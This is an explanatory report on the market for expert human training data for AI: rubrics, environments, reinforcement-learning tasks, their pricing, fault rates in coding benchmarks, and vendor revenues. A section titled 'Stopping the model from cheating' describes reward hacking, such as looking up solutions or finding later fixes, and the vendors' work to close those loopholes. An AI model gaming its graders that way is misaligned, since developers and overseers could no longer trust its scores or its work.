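# Expert human data as a purchased input to AI training, compared with compute

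## What AI developers buy when they buy human data

In the AI industry, human data means training material that people make to order for pay. For example, a tax accountant might write a model answer to a question about deductions, or a software engineer might prepare a bug to fix, along with tests to check the fix. The term excludes scraped web pages, logs of users' conversations and text that other models generate. Expert data is human data that takes professional or specialist knowledge to make. A vendor is an outside firm that recruits the people and sells their work to AI developers. The other big purchase in training is compute, which is processing time on specialised chips. Developers measure it in chip-hours.

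### Where human data enters training

Developers train a large language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific material. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more likely. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been trained to do what a user asks.

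Post-training deals with that mismatch. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large and varied datasets and then underwent substantial post-training. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as training on curated mathematics, science and code that prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

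Purchased human data goes mainly into post-training. The Chinese business-news feature *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a full record on the public web of the many small choices a lawyer makes in revising a contract, or an analyst in checking a set of accounts. Someone who has done the work has to reconstruct those choices.

Developers disclose their sources in broad categories. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists web crawls, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data, and preference data for reinforcement learning. The system card for the older Claude 4 models, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, named "data-labeling services and paid contractors". Reflection discloses more about reinforcement learning. It gathered several million problems from open-source collections,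 vendors, and its own automated pipelines, and kept nearly one million. It described the vendors' problems as good and hard, "but expensive".

### The products

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for a model to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used demonstrations to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts. One illustrative prompt is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A contractor given this prompt would write the story.

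A preference comparison asks less of the worker, who only judges which of two or more model answers is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers settles K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single sitting produced anywhere from 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI then trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a number r, so that the numbers would predict the rankings:

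probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B get the same number, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 50%; if A's number is higher by 2, it is about 88%. After this training, the reward model can score new answers without human input, so rankings on 33,000 prompts could guide reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

Rubrics are for work that has no single right answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge, usually another model, uses to score an answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at the vendor Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, then ideal answers, and then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. Each item took hours and included both a demonstration and a rubric.

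Some rubrics have forty or fifty criteria, and a few have more than a hundred, according to 虎嗅网. In one of its examples, a boss tells an assistant only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week. Criteria for that task could include whether the model identified the person from old messages, whether the meeting conflicts with anything in the calendar, and whether the email went to the right person with its attachment. In Beam's training on office work, the criteria are weighted, some subtract points, and a total above a set threshold counts as a pass.

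The Shanghai trip also needs an environment, the software setting in which the model acts. Here it is a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that change as the model uses them and reset afterwards. A task is an instruction to carry out in an environment, together with a grader, which is the test, rubric or model that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel as an environment. One task in it is to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw figures, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

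A single environment of that sort can hold hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold one, because a snapshot of a code repository just before a bug fix is cheap to set up. Some people in the industry use "environment" to mean a single task with its container, so counts and prices "per environment" may not be comparable.

Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, for benchmarks, and to make examples for imitation. Reinforcement learning is the main use; an employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. To make examples for imitation, the developer runs a model in the environment, keeps the attempts that succeed, and trains on them much as it would on demonstrations. Reflection prepared Beam for reinforcement learning this way, with filtered attempts by an earlier version of the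 model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that labs also use logs of old runs in midtraining, so purchased environments can contribute to that stage too.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task. In the method that Reflection and many others use, the model makes several rollouts of the same task, and their number is the group size. The grader scores each rollout, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sets out the comparison:

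advantage of a rollout = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

The update then makes the steps in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, in a group of eight rollouts, each pass might score 1 and each fail 0.

| Passes out of 8 | Average score | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
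| 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none failed |

In the top and bottom rows every rollout equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not move on account of that task. The chips ran all eight rollouts anyway. (Beam's scoring also charges for length, so a task the model always solves could still teach it to be brief. It could teach nothing more about getting the answer right.)

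How often all the rollouts in a group get the same result depends on the pass rate. If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of eight is uniform with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. That is under 1% of groups at p = 50%, 43% at 90%, and 85% at 2%. Bigger groups help with hard tasks. With 64 rollouts, a task with a 2% pass rate yields at least one success about 73% of the time. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from buyers, several of whom want a minimum pass rate of 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. They also heard that developers may drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, probably because they have harder tasks waiting. Uniform groups can't be the reason, since only about 6% of groups of eight are uniform at that pass rate.

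Developers handle dead groups in different ways. *DAPO*, which used groups of 16, discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding that filter raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) used groups of eight and found that the filter took much more compute and held accuracy back after about 75 steps. A method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) drops only the tasks that the model always solves. It keeps the ones the model never solves because a later version may solve some of them.

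### From video clips to simulated offices

AI developers at first bought human data in small amounts. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and pick the better clip in each pair. Each judgement took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The contractors needed no expertise, only a task description of a sentence or two. By 2022 OpenAI was using about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It found them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and screened them with a test.

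Over roughly the next two years, buyers moved on to expert answers. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that the work had shifted from crowd workers who sorted spam and marked stop signs to mathematics olympiad medallists and MIT and Harvard PhDs, who wrote out solution steps and scoring standards.

Tasks and environments became prominent in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI had trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and other labs adopted and broadened the approach. 凤凰网 also attributes the demand for rubrics to the need for checkable answers. Chatbots trained on people's ratings learned to sound clever but remained unreliable, except at coding, where a computer can check whether a program runs. There is no equivalent check for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics for judging them.

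Vendors still sell the older products. Anthropic's July 2026 summary includes preference data, and after Katya's first project at Mercor vanished within days, her next job there was to grade chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. The biggest change is in the time each unit takes. One of Katya's items took several hours, a few thousand times as long as the about four seconds spent on a pair of clips.

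### Who sells it

Expert networks such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing supply large numbers of people. One founder told Barber and Denain that the networks' appeal is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, though only about 30,000 work on its platform in a given week.

Environment start-ups supply software. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of these start-ups in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The two kinds of firm are becoming less distinct. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York company that builds copies of workplace software. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor's experts write the tasks and the graders, and Deeptune provides the programs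 those tasks run inside.

Software companies know the quirks of their own products better than anyone who builds a copy, and labs have formed partnerships with several, including Benchling for biology and Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think these firms probably help build environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms of the partnerships.

The last supplier is the developer itself. OpenAI is building an in-house human data team, and xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start. An in-house team avoids the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities private. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, for example, several rival labs largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not see what data they wanted most.

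### How human data differs from compute

Human data takes hours of skilled work to make but costs very little to reuse. Labs buy a copy of a website once and keep it for later models. They also reuse tasks within a single run. Beam's 100 million rollouts over nearly one million tasks average about a hundred attempts per task. Vendors sell some datasets exclusively to one lab at a higher price and others to several labs, which spreads the cost of the experts' time over more than one order. According to 虎嗅网, a lab may also rework 100,000 items into 300,000, after which the vendor has to offer data from a new branch of law or finance to make another sale.

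Training tasks lose value as models master them. When Beam's reinforcement learning began, the model reliably solved about 10% of its competitive-programming problems, and by the end it reliably solved about 70%. Those problems came from open collections and licences with coding sites, so the results don't show whether tasks commissioned from experts stay useful for longer. A task that is too easy for one model may still be about right for a weaker one. An environment usually stays useful for longer than its tasks, because a vendor can write harder tasks for the same software, such as a copy of Excel.

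Compute can be used only once. A second pass over the same tasks requires new chip-hours, and only the new weights and the logs remain from the first. Compute is more flexible than a rubric, though, because the same chips can train a model on contract law one day and organic chemistry the next.

A developer with a fixed budget can commission more tasks or run more rollouts on the tasks it owns. Running more rollouts per task lets the model learn something from a task it solves 2% of the time, but nothing from a task it always solves. At some solve rate between those two, the developer should start spending additional money on experts to write new tasks instead of on more rollouts.

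The same problem arises in judging claims about past AI progress. Kourabi and Patel write that for 18 months OpenAI's flagship models improved through post-training and more reinforcement-learning compute alone, on an unchanged base model. In the same article, they say the large volumes of data OpenAI bought played a key part in that post-training. Both inputs grew together, so readers cannot tell from the improvement alone how much each contributed.

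## Making and pricing one training task

A developer choosing between commissioning new tasks and running more rollouts on old ones needs to know what a task costs. In 2026 most tasks sell for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The price depends mainly on how many hours of skilled work go into writing and checking the task.

### Choosing a skill and finding someone who has it

Work usually starts from something the model does badly. 虎嗅网 describes a team that divided its model's work into a tree of more than twenty basic abilities and eighty or ninety job settings, then added data branch by branch and ran experiments to see which abilities improved. According to the same account, Anthropic and OpenAI take fields in order of economic value, including finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Choosing what to work on takes little more than researchers' time, but a bad choice can waste the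 whole order. Researchers may also choose less deliberately than that team did. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai tells vendors that researchers often don't know what data they want and are open to persuasion.

Next the vendor has to find people. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, 何允中, who works on post-training and evaluation at Scale AI, describes the trade-off between full-time staff and a crowd network. Full-time staff are more capable, but they are less flexible and produce less. A crowd network is more flexible, but its members vary in quality, so the vendor has to do more checking.

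Some of the experts come from outside the usual professions. The Information's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes Robby Hogle, a former investment banker who runs a heating and air-conditioning company in Michigan. Hogle had been checking AI models' work on financial modelling for the start-up micro1. In June 2026 micro1 asked him to also test models on tasks from his own company, such as supplier invoices and the payroll for 14 employees.

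Experts' pay varies by profession. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, uses $150 an hour as his example. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling quality are hard, but that finding experts isn't that hard.

### Writing the task and the reference solution

In his talk, Foody describes a legal environment that Mercor has published. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a project they worked on. They then outline a data room, the shared folder of documents behind a deal, including the file sizes. Models help write the documents, and Mercor loads them into copies of Google's office programs. One task is to find the maximum total liability of one oil company compared with another under a petroleum act. The answer depends on facts scattered through the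 folder.

The author also supplies a reference solution. For a task like the oil company one, that means working through the problem, so harder tasks take longer to write. Foody says some of Mercor's tasks take a person a few hours to complete and others up to a month. A month of full-time work at $150 an hour would cost about $24,000, more than twice the highest price he quotes. People who write the longest tasks probably either reuse work they have already done for an employer or client, or earn much less than $150 an hour.

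Developers can get coding tasks without having someone write each one. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks drawn from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to open-source projects. Each change that survives the first filters comes with a description of the problem, a fix and some tests. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes.

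Private material is worth more because models haven't seen it. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to turn their code into environments. 虎嗅网 reports that the Chinese vendor Humanlaya looks for the internal records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

If a task needs software to run in, the vendor has to choose how closely to copy the real product. A website copy costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Cheap copies can be useless. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors have a model throw together a buggy website. Deeptune, which Mercor bought, took two years to recreate hundreds of workplace applications, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

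### Building the grader

The grader can be a program, a rubric or both. A program can check exactly whether a payment reached a database, and it costs almost nothing to run, but it works poorly for grading a slide deck. 何允中 says that with an expert's rubric, even a model weaker than the one being trained can grade such work. Foody says that to write a rubric for a slide deck, the expert has to think of perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of mistakes that would spoil them. More criteria take more time to write, and 虎嗅网 reports that prices rise with the number of criteria.

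Experts can use a model to help write criteria, but Foody says a model can't reliably write them for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right, which is too noisy for training.

Mercor then tests the grader. It runs the task ten times with the model the customer wants to improve and scores each rollout. Human and model reviewers check whether the scores match the quality of the work. The test takes ten rollouts plus the reviewers' time, and Mercor has to repeat it after any major change to the rubric.

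### Finding out whether the task is possible

In a blind solve, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the reference solution. If the author has left out a necessary fact, the second expert will probably get stuck. The vendor must pay the second expert for several hours, so it may want to save the check for tasks that models never pass. One founder told Barber and Denain that buyers don't want a task with a 0% pass rate unless someone has solved it blind, because it might be impossible.

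Trial rollouts are cheaper. Several buyers set the minimum pass rate at 2% or 3%, as mentioned earlier, but other people in the trade put it elsewhere. Foody's ideal is a task that the model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16, which is a pass rate of 6% to 12%. seanzcai would accept harder ones. If a model never succeeds on the first try but succeeds within 30 tries 30% of the time, he considers the task trainable. For a single task with independent tries, the pass rate p follows from

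1 − (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.30, so p ≈ 1.2%

By his rule, a task the model never solves in 200 tries is useful only as a benchmark. But rollouts alone can't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones. A task with a true pass rate of 1.2% would fail all 200 tries about 9% of the time. A blind solve would show that such a task is possible.

Buyers may want tasks of varying difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the 0% tasks may become learnable as the model improves.

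A low pass rate is also easy to fake. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that some Chinese vendors join unrelated tasks into one very long one, leave the instructions ambiguous, or write a grader that rejects reasonable solutions. These tricks make a benchmark look hard, and a vendor can then sell data to help models improve on it. A buyer who looks only at pass rates will not notice the tricks, so someone has to read the failed rollouts.

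### Stopping the model from cheating

A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the work, which developers call reward hacking. In a coding task, for example, the model might look up the solution online or find the real fix in later versions of the project that the vendor forgot to delete. Reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to cheat.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. The vendor runs the model on the task, reads the rollouts that scored well, closes any loopholes and runs it again. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations", which use engineers' time and compute. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries, and presumably some of that pays for checks like these.

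### Acceptance by the buyer

The buyer has to decide how much of a delivery to inspect. Z Finance describes an order from a Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan (about $7) each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, and a second contractor passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or 3% to 6% of what the developer paid.

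Buyers like this one usually check only 3% to 5% of the items, so the contractors did the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer takes its sample from the start of the delivery. In a random sample of 3,000 items, about 2,850 would come from the scripts, so choosing items at random would have helped the buyer more than checking a larger number of them.

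Pasted model output is harder to catch when experts also use models legitimately. Foody expects lawyers to draft documents with them, so text that sounds like a model's is weak evidence of pasting. A researcher at a smaller lab told Barber and Denain that making sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs" is part of the grunt work. Trial rollouts help a little, since a task that a model wrote and can solve will often be too easy. seanzcai recommends that vendors document where each item came from. He also describes layered review, in which operations staff check the contractors and machine-learning engineers check the operations staff, though he calls this inefficient.

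The most direct test of a vendor's data is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Z Finance reports that Chinese developers now do this for each vendor and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help. The test requires compute and a batch large enough to make a measurable difference, so it can't identify individual bad tasks. The result also may not apply to other buyers, because the same batch often helps at one company and does nothing at another, according to Z Finance. Some vendors train models on their own data before delivery to show that it works.

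### What buyers pay

| Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task, usual range | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| Task from Mercor | $50–$10,000 | Sequoia Capital, 2026 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| Copy of a complex product | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
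| Recording of user behaviour, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–$440) | 虎嗅网, November 2026 |
| Recording of a full work process, China | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | 虎嗅网, November 2026 |

The Chinese quotes look similar to the American ones but are for different products. A recording shows how someone did a piece of work, and it doesn't necessarily come with a grader. Some of the recordings are user logs from companies that own popular apps, not human data. The quotes still show that Chinese developers will pay hundreds of dollars for a single example of professional work.

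Foody's price range starts lower and ends higher than Barber and Denain's earlier one. The difference isn't proof that prices changed during 2026, because Foody gave a single vendor's full range, while Barber and Denain reported what their interviewees usually see. Foody's example of a typical order is for legal tasks at $2,000 each, the top of Barber and Denain's range.

Exclusivity affects a task's price about as much as difficulty does. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. At that premium, a vendor earns the same from one exclusive buyer as from four or five non-exclusive buyers. Barber and Denain do not say which kind of deal their $200–$2,000 range describes, and a mixture of the two could explain much of the spread.

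Contracts usually cover many tasks. Barber and Denain heard of contracts between $300,000 and $500,000, and of others worth a million dollars or more per quarter. At $1,000 a task, the smaller contracts would cover 300 to 500 tasks.

Vendors also price by what the result is worth to the buyer. Foody says Mercor can start from a customer's goal, such as topping a leaderboard, and work backwards to how many tasks are needed and what to charge for each. Two buyers might therefore pay different prices for tasks that took the same number of hours to make.

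### Building a price from its parts

The vendor Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays a report by The Information. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so contractors' pay makes up nearly all of the direct cost. The remaining third has to cover employees' salaries and other overheads.

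The table below uses that two-thirds share and Foody's examples of $150 an hour and ten hours of human time per task. The division of hours and the rejection rate are assumptions, chosen so that an accepted task uses ten paid hours.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 5 hours × $150 | $750 |
| Blind solver | 2 hours × $150 | $300 |
| Reviewer | 1 hour × $150 | $150 |
| Expert pay per task started | sum of the above | $1,200 |
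| Expert pay per task accepted | $1,200 ÷ 0.8, as one in five fails the checks | $1,500 |
| Price | $1,500 ÷ ⅔ | $2,250 |

That leaves $750 for everything else. Suppose the task runs in a $20,000 copy of a website, and the copy supports 200 tasks, so it costs $100 per task. Suppose also that an engineer spends three hours on the grader at $100 an hour, and that trial rollouts cost another $100. The vendor then has $250 left for recruiting, management, sales and profit. A $300,000 copy of a complex product, spread over the same 200 tasks, would alone cost $1,500 per task. The vendor would have to charge for it separately or write far more tasks for it.

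The rejection rate strongly affects the price. If half the tasks failed the checks instead of one in five, expert pay per accepted task would rise to $2,400 and the price to $3,600.

By the same arithmetic, a $200 task, at the low extreme, leaves $133 for experts, which buys less than an hour of work at $150 an hour. A vendor charging $200 must be using cheaper workers, relying heavily on models, or selling the task several times. A $20,000 task, at the high extreme, pays for about 89 expert hours, or a little over two weeks of full-time work.

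Mercor's totals suggest that its average task is cheaper than the example. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. Revenue was growing and had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by June, so the second quarter probably brought in between $307 million (half the total) and $500 million (three months at June's rate). Foody says experts worked 2.5 million hours that quarter, so customers paid roughly $120 to $200 per expert hour, compared with $225 in the example. The experts' two-thirds share would be roughly $80 to $130 an hour.

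Foody also says that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. If each took ten hours, two such labs would need a million expert hours a month. Mercor's whole network supplied about 830,000, so many of those tasks must take well under ten hours.

茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The forecast comes from material for investors, so it may be optimistic. If direct costs were still almost all expert pay, a $2,250 task at a 56% margin would leave $990 for experts, or 6.6 hours at $150 an hour. Mercor could reach that margin with fewer hours per task, higher prices or more resale. It has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly smaller labs.

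### How many finished tasks are broken

Vendors don't publish error rates for the tasks they sell. The best figures come from audits of coding benchmarks, whose tasks also consist of instructions, an environment and a grader.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI chose them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

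In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem involved writing a tool to read type hints in Python code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named get_annotation, a name the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the instructions. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

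The audit covered a public benchmark, not training data that a developer bought. OpenAI also picked problems that its model struggled with, and faulty problems are bound to be more common among those. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. That is still a high rate, given that three engineers had approved each problem.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In one example reported by The Decoder, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two. Engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A review of only the tasks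 that models fail will tend to miss this kind of fault.

Both benchmarks reuse code changes that programmers made for one another, and OpenAI blames many of the faults on that. An expert who writes the instructions and the grader together can avoid some mismatches between them, but a vendor on a deadline may give a task fewer reviewers than OpenAI did. The fault rates for purchased tasks could therefore be lower or higher.

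Faults like these do more damage in training than in a benchmark. A grader that rejects every rollout, including the correct ones, wastes the compute. If a grader accepts only rollouts that use a particular function name, training makes other correct solutions less likely. A grader that checks too little will reward unfinished work. Mechanize, which sells environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs should pay more per task for this reason.

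More review would catch more faults, but it is expensive. If six engineers each spent an hour on a task at $150 an hour, the review would add $900 to the $2,250 in the example. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reduced the work with an automated filter that analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. This took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed to cover every task, but the engineers did not examine any faults that the filter missed.

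## Adding up what developers spend on human data

Developers rarely say how many tasks they buy, so their total spending can't be calculated from prices and quantities. It can be estimated by adding up either what vendors earn from AI developers or what developers say they pay. The two sums should agree, apart from the wages of people developers employ directly. The vendors' figures are much more complete. They suggest that developers spent around $4.5 billion on human data in 2025 and will spend around $8 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure could be wrong by more than $2 billion in either direction.

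### Revenue and run rate

Most vendors are private companies and choose which numbers to release. Some report a full year's revenue, but many prefer to report the run rate, also called annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company is growing fast, its run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year.

Mercor's run rate at the end of 2025 was more than twice its revenue for the year. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts the run rate at $760 million. The Information reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million ($614 million ÷ 1.7).

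The table lists the two measures separately. The Mercor, micro1 and Invisible figures include Sacra's estimates. A dash means no usable figure has been published.

| Vendor | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion (weak source) | – |
| Scale AI | $870 million | just under $1 billion | – |
| Mercor | – | about $361 million | $34.6 million at end of 2024; $760 million at end of 2025; $2 billion in June 2026; $3 billion in October 2026 |
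| Handshake, AI training only | – | – | nearly $1 billion in April 2026 |
| Turing | – | – | $300 million at end of 2024 |
| micro1 | – | – | $300 million in April 2026 |
| Invisible | $134 million | – | – |
| Ooak | – | – | over $100 million in December 2026 |

### Mercor

Mercor is the best-documented vendor because reporters have seen the documents it showed to investors. In the first half of 2026, $559 million of its $614 million in revenue, or about 91%, came from companies that make AI models. The other $55 million came from customers outside the scope of this estimate. Mercor's fundraising material lists the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers.

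Mercor's figures are for gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, including the two-thirds that goes to contractors. Gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend. If a vendor with the same split reported only what it kept after paying contractors, its figures would show about a third of what developers paid it.

Mercor's 2026 revenue has to be estimated because the year isn't over. Sacra estimates that the company's run rate rose from $2 billion in June to $3 billion at the end of October. If monthly revenue rose by the same amount each month from June through December, revenue would be about $1.44 billion for the second half of the year and about $2.05 billion for the whole year.

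That estimate is probably a little high. The same straight-line method gives $742 million for the first half, when the run rate rose from $760 million in December to $2 billion in June, but Mercor took in 17% less. Most of the growth must have come late in the half, or June was an unusually good month. If the second half also falls 17% short, revenue for the year will be about $1.8 billion. Taking 91% of the two estimates for the year gives $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion from model developers.

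The Information's 70% figure compares what Mercor earned in the first half of 2026 with what it earned in all of 2025, so growth from one first half to the next was much faster than 70%. 茄子 misreads the figure as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would mean that Mercor earned $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone.

Subtracting what other customers spend from Mercor's revenue makes little difference now, but it soon could. According to 茄子, Mercor expects AI start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. Mercor's total revenue would then overstate developers' spending more than threefold. Mercor made this forecast while seeking new investment, so the change may come later than it expects.

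### Scale AI

Published figures for Scale AI's 2024 revenue range from $870 million to $1.5 billion. The lowest is the most reliable, because The Information took it from documents shown to investors and Scale gave Forbes the same number for *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

The higher figures are for annual recurring revenue, which is a run rate for continuing contracts. In May 2024 Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that it would reach $1.4 billion by the end of the year. Scale then missed its target for ordinary revenue by about 15%, so it may well have missed this forecast too. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, however, estimates that recurring revenue reached $1.5 billion.

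We can check that the $1.5 billion wasn't revenue against Scale's lifetime total. Scale has brought in $2.5 billion over its history, according to Forbes, and nearly $1 billion of that came in 2025. If another $1.5 billion had come in 2024, almost nothing would be left for the eight years before. With $870 million in 2024, the earlier years come to a little over $600 million, which is believable for a fast-growing company.

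In June 2025, Fortune (2025) repeated an earlier Bloomberg report that Scale expected sales of $2 billion that year. Meta bought 49% of the company the same month, several rival labs cut back their orders, and Scale's sales for the year were about half the forecast. Articles that present the $2 billion as actual sales therefore give about twice the true figure. Scale AI (2026) reports "over $1B in new business" in 2025, which probably means contracts signed, so some of that work could fall in later years.

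Scale also has an applications business that builds AI software for companies and governments, and Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) describes the company as moving further in that direction. Scale AI's review of 2025 doesn't split revenue between data and applications, so the split here is a guess. If applications brought in $200 million to $300 million in 2025, that leaves $700 million to $800 million for data. Applications were probably smaller in 2024, and subtracting $70 million to $270 million for them leaves $600 million to $800 million for data.

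Scale AI reports that its data business grew strongly in 2025, with the best results after the Meta deal. But its total revenue grew by less than 15%, and revenue from its applications business more than doubled in the second half, which leaves little room for strong growth in data. Some of the data work was for robotics companies, and Scale delivered more than 150,000 hours of recordings and other material to them. That counts as human data, but little of it needs professional knowledge.

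There is no 2026 revenue figure for Scale, so the estimate below assumes $600 million to $900 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that Scale cut dozens of jobs in early December from the team that serves AI labs. The company says it is still investing in that business.

### Surge AI

Surge matters most to the total for 2024 and 2025, but there is little evidence about its revenue. Edwin Chen founded and built the company without outside investors, so reporters have no fundraising documents to consult. Nguyen (2025), in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*, cites Forbes's figure of $1.2 billion for 2024. Anonymous sources told Reuters it was more than $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The two figures are close enough to support an estimate of $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion.

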